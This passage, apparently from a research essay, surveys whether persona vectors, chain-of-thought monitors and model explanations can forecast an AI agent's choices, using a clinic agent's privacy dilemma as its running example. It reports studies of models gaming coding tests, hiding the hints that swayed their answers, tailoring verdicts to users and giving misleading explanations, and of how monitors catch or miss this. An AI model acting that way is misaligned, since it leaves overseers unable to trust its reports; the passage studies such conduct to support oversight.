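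Approving of a statement is also different from choosing between two options. The clinic's agent may strongly support both "protect patients' privacy" and "warn people who are in danger". A forecast of how it would choose between them would depend on the difference between two high scores, and a small error in either score could reverse the forecast.

### When two traits conflict

Trait vectors have the same problem. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) examined 53 traits in two small open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Both models showed strong empathy and trustworthiness without any steering. A similar profile for the clinic's agent would describe it as very compassionate and very trustworthy on average. But the manager couldn't tell from those averages which trait prevails when compassion for the sister favours a warning and the patient's trust favours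 silence.

The effects of traits may not simply add up, either. When Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B along two vectors at once, trying all 171 pairs of 19 general traits, some pairs suppressed both traits, although each trait responded well when steered alone. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) reports that the geometry of trait vectors helped predict how single traits affect safety in Llama-3.1-8B, but missed some effects of combined traits in Qwen3.5-9B. The obvious remedy is to collect choices from dilemmas in which the traits clash, then fit an equation that predicts those choices from the projections and includes a term for the combination. This would lose much of the method's appeal, which is that it can work without a record of choices.

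Some traits are hard to capture. Gpt-oss-20b refused to write examples of "evil" answers, so the standard method produced no vector, and Zeng and colleagues had to use one from a retrained version of the model.

A vector can also lose accuracy when the model takes on another character. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that models encode the same trait differently depending on the persona they have adopted. When Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on the default assistant and applied it to an "evil" persona, the probe's predictions had a correlation of only 0.24 with that persona's preferences. For a version of Qwen that further training had made sadistic, the correlation was essentially zero. Ordinary updates may be less of a problem, since *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions formed early in training could still steer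 a model after the later stages that turn it into an assistant. That result is about steering, so a forecaster would still have to check that the projections predict behaviour.

### Who can use the activations

The clinic's manager can't compute these projections if the agent runs on a closed model such as Claude or GPT, whose developers don't release the activations. The persona-vector tests described here used open models, many with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and it is uncertain how well the results carry over to the strongest systems.

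Defenders can reply that developers have access to their own models. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic-led study, found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model. Developers could therefore build persona vectors for their frontier models and give customers a score for each message, though customers would have to trust the developer's evidence that the scores predict anything. Developers also hold the raw chains of thought that outsiders often can't see, so they are in the best position to test whether activations or written reasoning better predict what a closed model will choose.

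## The case for reading the reasoning

Almost every forecast so far uses information that exists before a model starts to reason, such as a coded fact, a position on a scale or an activation at the end of the prompt. People who favour reading the chain of thought argue that the reasoning affects what the model does, so a forecast that ignores it leaves out evidence. Their case is strongest for a monitor that watches a run in progress, like the clinic's in April. Whether reasoning from past runs helps to predict new choices is a separate question.

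### Why hard tasks put reasoning into text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* begins its argument with how current models work. Nearly all of them are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed series of layers. Results move only from earlier layers to later ones, so a model can use a late result in an early layer only by writing it down as a token and then processing that token. The model can therefore take only a limited number of steps without writing anything, and any longer chain of steps has to pass through the text, which serves as its working memory.

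So far, people can usually understand a model's reasoning, because models first learn to write from human language. Developers also mostly reward a reasoning model for its final answer and not for how it got there, so training puts less pressure on the reasoning to look harmless. Models that exploit a flaw in a test have often written something like "Let's hack" in their reasoning first.

The paper separates tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning from tasks where it only tends to write it out. An agent probably needs the text to plan how to leak a patient's record and hide the evidence, but it may not need it to decide whether to warn the sister. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, found that without any chain of thought, GPT-5.5 could answer about half of the questions that take people roughly three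 minutes. Many people could decide whether to warn the sister in that time. So in a simple dilemma, the monitor depends on the model's habit of writing out its reasoning, which is less reliable than a need to do so.

### Incomplete reasoning can still be informative

A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Many are not, but monitoring does not require faithfulness. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that skips the step 2 × 2 = 4 during a long multiplication. Its reasoning is incomplete, but a reader who knows that 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow it. The paper calls reasoning monitorable if a monitor can use it to predict some property of the model's behaviour.

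The evaluation group METR tested the difference in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave three models, including Claude Opus 4, maths questions too hard for them and a clue to each answer. A model that answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue. In one of METR's invented illustrations, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, then moves on to adding 16 and 7. This gives a false explanation of where the calculation came from but shows all the arithmetic.

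METR wrote 131 clues, from trivial to complex. In 21,272 runs the clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning, and in only three of these did a model plausibly hide both the steps and the clue. METR then gave another model, o3, the question, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and had it judge whether there had been one. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of the runs that didn't. It also caught about 99% of the runs that used a clue simple enough to need no written reasoning, even though the models often didn't admit to using it.

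The questions with clues were harder than those without, which may have helped o3 tell them apart. METR also needed a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues consistently. Noticing that a model copied an answer is also easier than judging how it will weigh privacy against safety.

### Uplift and the noise ceiling

How much can reading the reasoning add to a forecast? Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, answer this by comparing three kinds of monitor. All of them try to determine some fact about the model's output, such as whether the agent warns the sister. A prompt-only monitor sees the prompt, a chain-of-thought monitor sees the prompt and the reasoning, and an output monitor sees the prompt and the output itself. The uplift is:

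δ = α_CoT − α_prompt

Here α_CoT is the accuracy of the best possible chain-of-thought monitor, and α_prompt is the accuracy of the best possible prompt-only monitor. Both are ideal forecasters with exact knowledge of how the model behaves. Data on the model's past choices therefore can't improve the prompt-only monitor's predictions, so α_prompt is the noise ceiling. Uplift is how much reading the reasoning can raise accuracy above that ceiling. If the agent gives a warning in six runs out of ten and its reasoning always reveals the choice, the uplift is 100% − 60%, or 40 points.

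Anwar and colleagues prove that uplift has a limit:

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

X is the prompt, Z is the chain of thought, and Y is the fact to be predicted. The conditional mutual information I(Y; Z | X) is the average amount by which reading Z reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who has already seen X. If it is zero, even the most skilled reader cannot predict Y any better by reading Z.

Reasoning that affects the output doesn't always help predict a model's choice, because it may affect a different part of the output. Suppose the clinic's agent spends its whole chain of thought choosing between a formal and a friendly tone. Reading that reasoning would help predict the wording of the agent's message, but not who will receive it.

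Real monitors may also do worse than an ideal one, either because they misinterpret what the reasoning implies about the output or because they interpret it correctly but still misjudge the fact in question. Anwar and colleagues expect the second error to be larger with current models, since monitors sometimes accept a misleading justification even when they have interpreted it correctly.

### Routine and unusual messages

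Uplift can be close to zero for most of the clinic's mail and very large for a few messages. Suppose that for each type of message the agent's reasoning takes one of two equally common courses, with these invented chances of a warning:

| Message | Chance of a warning, by course of reasoning | Best accuracy from the prompt | Best accuracy from the reasoning | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for an appointment | 0% or 2% | 99% | 99% | 0 |
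| Vague complaint about a relative | 10% or 40% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Explicit threat | 10% or 90% | 50% | 90% | 40 points |

With the appointment, the model's choice is almost certain before we read its reasoning. With the vague complaint, the reasoning changes the odds, but silence remains the better guess whichever way the reasoning goes. Accuracy therefore stays the same, though the Brier score improves slightly, from 0.188 to 0.165. Smolin and Wilder's results fit this pattern, since a belief that changes during reasoning alters the decision only if it crosses the model's threshold. With the threat, the best prediction depends on the reasoning.

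Reading the reasoning cuts the error rate on messages that contain a threat from 50% to 10%. But if only five messages in a hundred contain one, average accuracy rises by just two percentage points, and a study that sampled the clinic's mail at random would make reading the reasoning look nearly worthless.

Some unusual messages also contain the equivalent of Meehl's broken leg, an important fact that the equation has no feature for. Suppose a patient mentions that he is parked outside his sister's house, and the agent gives a warning in 80% of runs. The equation predicts no warning, so it is right only 20% of the time, while someone who reads the agent's reasoning is right 95% of the time. But someone who read only the patient's message could have predicted the warning and been right 80% of the time. So 60 of the 75 points gained over the equation come from noticing the detail in the message,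 and reading the reasoning adds the other 15.

If a model always makes the same choice in the same case, the ideal prompt-only monitor is never wrong, so uplift is zero by definition, even when no real forecaster could have worked out the choice from the prompt. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out practical advantages such as reasoning making information easier to extract. Reading the reasoning may therefore help people and real monitors more than the formal uplift indicates, especially with models as consistent as GPT-4.1.

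### OpenAI's tests

The largest set of experiments comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper presented at ICML 2026. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises it. The researchers built 13 evaluations of three kinds:

- Intervention evaluations change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and ask whether a monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer.
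- Process evaluations use problems with only a few possible solutions and ask whether a monitor can tell which steps the model took.
- Outcome-property evaluations use tasks where the result shows whether the model did something, such as cheating on a coding test, and ask whether a monitor can detect it.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines the score, g-mean², as the share of true cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72. One that flags everything catches every true case but scores zero because it clears no innocent ones.

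Intervention evaluations also have to estimate how many answers the hint caused, because a model may have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it chooses B in 20% of runs without the hint and in 80% with it. The hint then caused at least three quarters of the B answers (60 of the 80 percentage points), but there is no way to tell which ones. The monitor therefore gets a full score for detection if it flags at least three quarters of the B answers.

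This calculation is unreliable when the hint has little effect. One model that Guan and colleagues tested seemed to become harder to monitor late in training, but it had almost stopped responding to the intervention, so its score was mostly noise. They now sample each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without, use 60% of the samples to decide whether the hint has a real effect, and compute the score from the rest. Using the same samples for both steps would favour questions where the effect looked large by chance.

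In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answer. Models were also easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. A small model that reasons at length can match the ability of a larger one that reasons briefly and is easier to monitor, though it costs more to run. Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", also helped, mostly because of the reasoning it wrote before replying.

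Part of this advantage comes from the design of the tests. An intervention evaluation tests whether a monitor can identify why the model gave an answer, and a one-letter answer contains little evidence of the reason. These evaluations therefore measure something other than Anwar and colleagues' uplift, which concerns facts about the output. A monitor could be good at explaining choices afterwards but mediocre at forecasting them.

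One of the worst results came from Scruples, the evaluation closest to a moral dilemma. OpenAI used this set of ethical judgements to test whether monitors can detect a model adjusting its verdict to please the user, and monitorability was very low. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason. Only 15% of GPT-OSS-20B's chains of thought on Scruples contained a stretch of reasoning that changed the probability of the model's final answer by more than ten percentage points, compared with 42% of the larger GPT-OSS-120B's on difficult science questions. The difference in model size makes the comparison imperfect, but it is consistent with the idea that a model can settle many ethical questions without needing to write out its reasoning.

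The same paper includes a real forecasting test, in which a monitor read a harmful request and the first part of a small model's reasoning, then predicted whether the finished answer would be safe. Its accuracy, averaged across safe and unsafe answers so that guessing scores 50%, was between 64% and 68% on three benchmarks. A probe trained on the model's activations at the same point scored 69% to 74%. The researchers then trained the model to write reasoning that carried more information about its output, and the monitor's scores rose to between 70% and 75%. Uplift therefore depends partly on how a developer trains the model.

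### What the visible answer omits

Many users never see a model's chain of thought, only its answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, measured how much they miss. He gave 12 open models 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a stolen answer key, and collected the 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. He then searched the reasoning and the answer for words related to the hint:

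| Where the hint appears | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

In one case, Step-3.5-Flash correctly worked out that the answer to an anatomy question was A, noted that the answer key listed C, and answered with only the letter "C". Step-3.5-Flash mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its visible answer 94.7% of the time, compared with 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B.

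Much of the 55.4% reflects terse answers, not concealment, because a one-letter answer can't mention anything. Young's keywords also include common words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which could appear by chance in thousands of words of reasoning. The 11.8% is uncertain because Young counted a model as influenced whenever it gave the hinted wrong answer, but it might sometimes have made that mistake anyway and had no influence to report. Even so, readers will learn much more about what influenced a model's choice from its reasoning than from its answer.

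### Problems with the tests

Reruns of OpenAI's evaluations have exposed several weaknesses. Most hints have too little effect to use. With three small versions of DeepSeek-R1, only about 16% of the science questions and 3% to 5% of one set of maths problems passed the filter for a real effect. The questions that pass also differ between models, so two models' scores may not be based on the same ones. This is a problem because developers now use the method to compare models, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does with Beam and GLM-5.3-Flash.

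Process evaluations can measure how often a monitor misses a solution the model used, but not how often it raises a false alarm. If a model solves the problem, it is assumed to have used one of the known solutions, so a monitor that finds none is counted as having missed it. This makes the monitor look worse than it is when the model has invented a new solution. When the model fails, nobody knows whether it tried a known solution, so there are no cases in which the monitor would clearly be wrong to report one.

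Outcome-property evaluations are the most relevant to an agent's choices, but they need clear cases of misbehaviour, which can be hard to find. One of them sets coding tasks with limits that are meant to be impossible to meet, so that any model that passes must have cheated. On one task with a limit of 96 characters, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a valid solution in 93, although the reference solution was 1,317 characters long. On another, the model decided that the 20-character limit had to be a typing error and raised the limit. Whether that counts as cheating is debatable, and on the tasks that limit length, a stricter definition of cheating raised the monitor's score by about 17 points. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports no result for the only outcome-property dataset that OpenAI had released, because the model never misbehaved on it.

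### The missing comparison with past choices

These experiments would not test fitted models even with better tasks, because the monitor that reads the reasoning is compared with one that reads only the actions and final answer from a single run and has no record of earlier runs. If the first monitor does better, that shows that reasoning is better evidence about a run than the actions in it, but the monitor could still do worse than an equation fitted to a thousand earlier choices.

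Young's data show how well such a record can predict a model's choices. DeepSeek-R1 followed the professor's wrong opinion on 328 of the 498 questions, and GPT-OSS-120B on only 71. A forecaster who knew just these two rates would predict that DeepSeek-R1 always follows the professor and GPT-OSS-120B never does. Without reading any reasoning, the forecaster would be right about 66% of the time for DeepSeek-R1 and 86% for GPT-OSS-120B. A monitor that correctly forecast 80% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers from its reasoning would do worse than this rule.

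A fair test at the clinic would compare three forecasters, all with access to the agent's past choices. The first would be a fitted equation, the second would read the new message, and the third would read both the message and the agent's reasoning until just before it acts. The difference in scores between the first two would show how much accuracy is lost by leaving out most of the message, and the difference between the last two would show how much the reasoning adds. The test would need many unusual messages, scored separately, because all three forecasters would probably do equally well on routine mail.

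## Whether explanations improve forecasts of the next choice

The clinic's manager can't read the agent's reasoning about future messages, but she can read what it wrote about last month's. Several studies test whether reading such explanations helps. As in Hong and Roth's experiment with factual questions, an observer predicts a model's answer to a related question, with or without seeing its explanation of the original answer. The related question is usually a counterfactual, a version of the original with some details changed, so researchers call the observer's success counterfactual simulatability. The explanation is about a different case, so it can't simply give away the choice, as can happen when researchers feed a model's unfinished reasoning to classifiers.

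Explanations have improved forecasts in some of these tests but not in others. In a test of 18 recent models, the most useful explanations reduced the observers' errors by about a third overall, but explanations helped far less with moral dilemmas.

### Five hundred answers against ten

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) is the earliest of these tests and the only one that includes a logistic regression fitted to hundreds of a model's answers. Its yes-or-no questions cover 12 topics related to safety, including moral dilemmas, harmful requests and power-seeking, and were generated from templates with five blanks. In one template, a doctor at a small hospital can save either a group of patients or a single patient, and the blanks specify who the patients are and what might follow from saving them. Each template produced 500 training questions and 50 test questions. The test questions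 included phrases that never appeared in training, so a forecaster could not rely on finding a near-copy of a test question in the training set.

The task was to predict the probability that a model would answer "yes". The logistic regression learned from all 500 training answers for a template. It used a numerical summary of each question's wording instead of coded features, so it had far more weights than the small equation an analyst might fit for the clinic. The rival forecaster, GPT-4, received the ten training questions most similar to the test question and the model's answers to them. In some runs it also received an explanation of each answer, such as the model's step-by-step justification or a similar question that the model had answered quite differently.

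Mills and colleagues scored the forecasts with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

penalty = p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

Here p is the model's real probability of answering "yes" and q is the forecast. A perfect forecast has a penalty of zero, and forecasting 60% when the truth is 80% has a penalty of 0.09. The average penalties for the two models they studied were:

| Forecaster | Model with 3 billion parameters | Model with 7 billion parameters |
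|---|---|---|
| Average of the training answers | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Logistic regression, 500 answers | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4, 10 answers | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4, 10 answers with the model's own justifications | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4, 10 answers with contrasting questions | 0.09 | 0.08 |

None of the explanations lowered the average penalty by more than about 0.01, and the larger model's own justifications made GPT-4's forecasts slightly worse. GPT-4 did slightly better with ten answers than the regression did with 500. But that comparison is biased against the regression, because Mills and colleagues generated several hundred templates per topic and kept the 15 on which logistic regression did worst. On an unselected set, the regression might well have done better than GPT-4. Even on the selected moral dilemmas, the regression forecast the larger model better than GPT-4 did (0.06 against 0.08),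 but the smaller model worse (0.17 against 0.12).

The explanations probably failed because they contained little useful information. GPT-4 could use a good explanation, as Mills and colleagues showed by replacing the language model with a known equation in five variables. GPT-4's penalty was 0.54 without an explanation, 0.30 with a vague description of which blanks mattered and in which direction, and 0.16 with the exact weights. The regression's penalty was 0.35.

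Ten people also each spent 40 hours making forecasts for five of the topics. No type of explanation clearly improved their overall accuracy, and GPT-4 outperformed them on almost every topic. However, both models they forecast were small even for 2023, and current systems may produce much better explanations.

### A third of the errors

Explanations from recent models have been more useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. In six of the seven datasets, each question gives 8 to 13 coded facts about a case and requires a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave. Paired questions differ in at most two facts. The seventh consists of Moral Machine dilemmas.

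Five language models, four of them also among the 18, acted as forecasters. Each predicted the answer to the changed question with and without the explanation. Mayne and colleagues then calculated the normalized simulatability gain:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

This is the share of the forecasters' errors that the explanations remove, after subtracting any new errors they cause. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.50% to 82.05%, so the gain was 9.55 / 27.50, or 34.7%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37% and was lowest for the smallest model.

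Randomness in the models' answers accounts for only part of the remaining errors. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly to find out how accurate a forecaster would be if it always predicted a model's most common answer. Their results imply a noise ceiling of about 94% for Qwen3-32B and 97% for Gemma 3 27B, while the forecasters given explanations reached about 81% for both.

Explanations also helped less when the new case was less like the old one. For Qwen3-32B, the gain fell steadily as the researchers let paired questions differ in up to one, three and then five facts. This matters to the clinic's manager because a patient's next message may differ from earlier ones in many more ways.

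These were mostly explanations written for the user, not raw chains of thought. The Qwen models' full reasoning is available, so Mayne and colleagues could compare the two. The reasoning also helped the forecasters, but less than the explanations did, even though it was much longer (722 words on average, against 135). The forecasters may have had trouble finding the deciding factor in so much text.

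### A principle that did not predict the next choice

The average gain was 43% on the diabetes questions but only 6.0% on the Moral Machine dilemmas. On those dilemmas, reading the explanations made forecasts significantly worse for six of the smaller models. For Gemma 3 12B the gain was −30%, so the forecasters made almost a third more errors with the explanations than without them.

For example, GPT-5.2 was given a dilemma in which a car with failed brakes would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. It chose to continue, and explained that since the numbers were equal, it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the victims' genders, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on both versions.

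The explanation left out the victims' sex, so anyone who believed it would have predicted the second choice wrongly. An equation with a weight for sex would have predicted both choices correctly. An analyst would have had reason to include that weight, because GPT-4 had clearly preferred to spare women in earlier Moral Machine tests.

In another dilemma with five deaths either way, GPT-5.2 said that it had picked an option arbitrarily because it had to choose. That may be an honest explanation, but it doesn't help a reader predict the next choice. Even when a model has no settled reason for its choice, an equation fitted to its past choices may still detect a slight preference.

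Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five forecasters are wrong after reading it. This happened in 7.7% of GPT-5.2's cases and 6.4% of Claude Opus 4.5's. They found little evidence that the explanations concealed prejudice. In the income questions, for example, explanations were misleading more often when the person's education or occupation changed, but no more often when their race, sex or age did. The models seem to describe poorly how they use the most relevant facts, which is a problem for forecasters even without any concealment.

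### Another model's explanation does nearly as well

An explanation could help a forecaster without revealing anything specific to the model that wrote it. For instance, a sensible discussion of heart disease might remind the forecaster which symptoms any well-informed reader would consider important. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer.

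The models' own explanations consistently improved forecasts more than replacements written by other models, but not by much. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. In the other four families, the difference was between 1.7 and 3.0 percentage points. About nine tenths of the benefit therefore came from information that another capable model could supply. On the Moral Machine dilemmas, the difference was only 0.9 points.

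Explanations help partly by making forecasters less likely to predict that the changed facts will change the answer when it stays the same. Among pairs where the answer stayed the same, forecasters' rates of this error ranged from 17% to 39% without explanations and from 12% to 20% with them. A rule that always predicts no change would never make this error, so it would be a useful additional baseline.

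Still, a model's explanation can contain information specific to that model. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised how recently the person had joined, while Claude's mentioned low pay, an entry-level job, age and education. When the researchers gave the employee longer service and more education, the models' predictions differed. All five forecasters predicted correctly after reading the explanation from the model they were forecasting, and incorrectly after reading the other model's. The clinic's manager would hope to find this sort of information about priorities in the agent's past reasoning.

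### Can a model predict itself better than outsiders can?

Mayne and colleagues interpret the advantage of models' own explanations as evidence of privileged access, meaning a model has information about itself that outsiders can't get from its behaviour. If so, the manager might predict the agent's choices better by asking it what it would do than by studying its record.

Experiments on self-prediction have had mixed results. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, cite work by Felix Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own output for a given input more accurately than another model could. Binder's team found no such advantage in predicting whether a hint had influenced an answer, but Belinda Li and colleagues did.

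In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest of these tests. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 examples of how changes to a prompt affected Qwen's behaviour, then compared the two models' predictions about new cases. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. When the researchers reversed the roles, Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did.

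Both models are small, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that an advantage might appear only with more training data. For now, there is little reason to expect an agent to forecast its own choices better than another model trained on the same records.

### Unexpected behaviour in real conversations

The same study raises more serious doubts about explanations. Karvonen and colleagues ran models on real user conversations, rather than starting from coded facts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for unexpected behaviour. Claude then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour occurred after each edit.

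In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code that generates random numbers, stating the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but "max" did not set the maximum. When Claude renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. An analyst who chose in advance which features to record would be unlikely to include the names of the inputs.

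These experiments produced a large set of forecasting questions. The forecaster reads a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the chance that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. An edit counts as changing the behaviour if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moves by at most 15. The edits that had no effect are plausible distractors, since Claude had thought them worth testing.

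Karvonen and colleagues then asked Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to explain their behaviour, and showed the explanations to five forecasters, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The explanations did not improve any forecaster's predictions about either model. Three tools for interpreting the activations of Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 27B did not help either.

The researchers also trained the Qwen models to write detailed reports on the causes of their behaviour. These reports helped the weaker forecasters but made the stronger ones less accurate. The reports contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong, and the stronger forecasters were capable enough to work out what those claims implied, which led them to wrong predictions.

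The models gave all of these explanations after the behaviour, and they had not written out any reasoning before answering. The result is therefore stronger evidence against after-the-fact justifications than against chains of thought. When Karvonen and colleagues turned reasoning on for Qwen3-8B, a forecaster that could see the reasoning reached an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.81 in the tests without reasoning. The reasoning may have helped, but the forecasting questions also changed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

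Some of that reasoning left out the main influence on the choice. When a user asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning mentioned the show's popularity. The show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only four of 30 responses. Someone who read the original reasoning would have expected the model to keep choosing the show, while a regression that included list position would have predicted the change.

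### Why the results disagree

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the type of task explains why their result differs from that of Mayne and colleagues. In the heart disease questions, every possible reason is among the coded facts, so a useful explanation only has to indicate which ones the model relied on. The next question changes one or two facts from the same list. In a long conversation, anything from a stray phrase to the name of a variable could have caused the model's choice, and the model has to identify the cause unaided. Karvonen's team also selected behaviour that was hard to explain. Common sense predicts such behaviour poorly, so a good explanation should be able to help more, but it is also harder to write.

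Hase and Potts found a similar difference within a single study. They trained models to write chains of thought from which another model, the forecaster, could predict their answers to changed questions. The training raised the forecaster's score by 35 points when the change removed a planted cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. It raised accuracy by only 2 points for more general changes, such as asking about different entities or inverting the question. For the general changes, they kept only questions on which the model and the forecaster disagreed about the right answer, so the forecaster could not succeed by giving its own answer. Models can learn to mention a single, recognisable influence much more easily than to describe how they reason in general.

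At the other extreme, chains of thought were very informative in Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. They asked three small models questions about a passage of text, and had GPT-5-mini forecast each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The gains in exactly correct forecasts were:

| What the forecaster saw | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
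| The model's chain of thought | 18 to 24 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 10 to 17 |
| An explanation written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| The most influential word or short phrase | −1 to 1 |

A separate method identified the influential text by altering the passage and observing how the model's answer changed. The second row is therefore the closest available comparison between reasoning and stated feature weights, though the forecaster saw only the sentence, not a numerical weight. The chain of thought improved forecasts more, but much of what it conveyed seems to have been about the passage, because Llama's reasoning improved forecasts of the other two models' answers by 18 points, compared with 24 points for Llama's own.

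In one published example, GPT-5-mini had to predict a model's answer to a question about when an Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning it saw included the fact that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, so GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. Using such a direct clue is very different from learning how an agent weighs privacy against safety.

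The strength of the forecaster also matters. Mayne and colleagues' results for their five forecasters, averaged over the models being predicted, were:

| Forecaster | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% |
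| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% |

GPT-5 mini was more accurate without explanations than Qwen3-32B was with them. The comparison isn't exact, because the two strongest forecasters made far fewer predictions than the others. But in Hong and Roth's earlier study of factual questions, explanations also helped the stronger automated forecaster less, raising its accuracy by about 15 points, compared with about 31 for the weaker one. Claude Opus 4.8 is more capable than any of the forecasters in the table, which may be another reason explanations did not help it in the tests on real conversations. A clinic that forecasts with a leading model should expect explanations to improve accuracy by less than the headline figures.

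People benefited least from explanations. The 28 participants in Hong and Roth's earlier study were right 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them, and a test of this size could not reliably detect a gain smaller than seven points. Meanwhile, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One participant was misled by an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. Experts who had studied hundreds of traces might do better than volunteers reading one explanation at a time, but a fluent explanation can make people feel that they understand a model even when their forecasts have hardly improved.

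### The missing record of past choices

Most of these studies, like OpenAI's tests of monitors, give neither forecaster a record of the model's past choices. Both forecasters see only one earlier answer or conversation. This omission matters because a longer record can reveal much of what an explanation would.

Suppose the agent gave a warning after a message that contained an explicit threat and came with a request for help from a nurse. The manager doesn't know whether the threat or the request prompted the warning, so she gives each a 50% chance. The agent then says it acted because of the threat. If such explanations are right 80% of the time, the chance that the threat prompted the warning rises to 80%.

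Now suppose her records also include a message with a threat but no nurse, and the agent gave a warning then too. If the agent warns 90% of the time when the feature that matters to it is present, and 10% of the time when it is absent, this one choice raises the chance that the threat is what matters to 90%. Adding the explanation raises it only to 97%. With hundreds of varied cases, the explanation would add almost nothing about these two features. It could still be valuable if it mentioned something nobody had coded, such as the patient's remark that he is parked outside his sister's house.

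Karvonen and colleagues trained each Qwen model on about 37,000 to 40,000 results from earlier experiments, then had it predict how new edits would affect its behaviour. The trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and only read the conversation. When the researchers put back cases they had removed for reasons such as having no clear cause, the trained models did slightly better than Claude, with AUCs higher by 0.015 for the small model and 0.033 for the large one. Most of this advantage came from the cases with the vaguest causes, as one would expect if a record of past behaviour is most useful where reasons are hardest to put into words. But the trained forecasters were language models with billions of parameters, so their success doesn't show that a small equation would have done as well.

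Mayne and colleagues' data would suit a small equation much better. Each heart disease question, for example, consists of 13 coded facts, and an analyst could fit a logistic regression to several hundred of GPT-5.2's answers without reading any explanations. Forecasters reached 82% accuracy with GPT-5.2's explanations, compared with 72.5% with a single earlier answer, but the explanations' advantage over a regression might be smaller. Freedman and Toni's five-number equations predicted GPT-5-mini's choices with about 82% accuracy or better, although their cases had only four attributes.

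## Whether the decision is settled before the reasoning is written

Explanations may help so little with moral dilemmas because models often choose before they write any reasoning. If the clinic's agent has in effect decided to warn the sister by the time it finishes reading the patient's message, it can only report or rationalise that decision in its chain of thought. A simple predictor that uses only the message might then do as well as someone who reads all the reasoning. But if the agent decides while it writes, any forecast made before the reasoning is written leaves out part of what determines the choice.

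In open models, researchers can often predict a choice before the model writes any reasoning. These predictions are most accurate for simple decisions, such as whether to use a tool, and much less accurate for hard questions. Reasoning also changes some outcomes, and even a very accurate early prediction doesn't prove that the reasoning had no effect.

### How to date a decision

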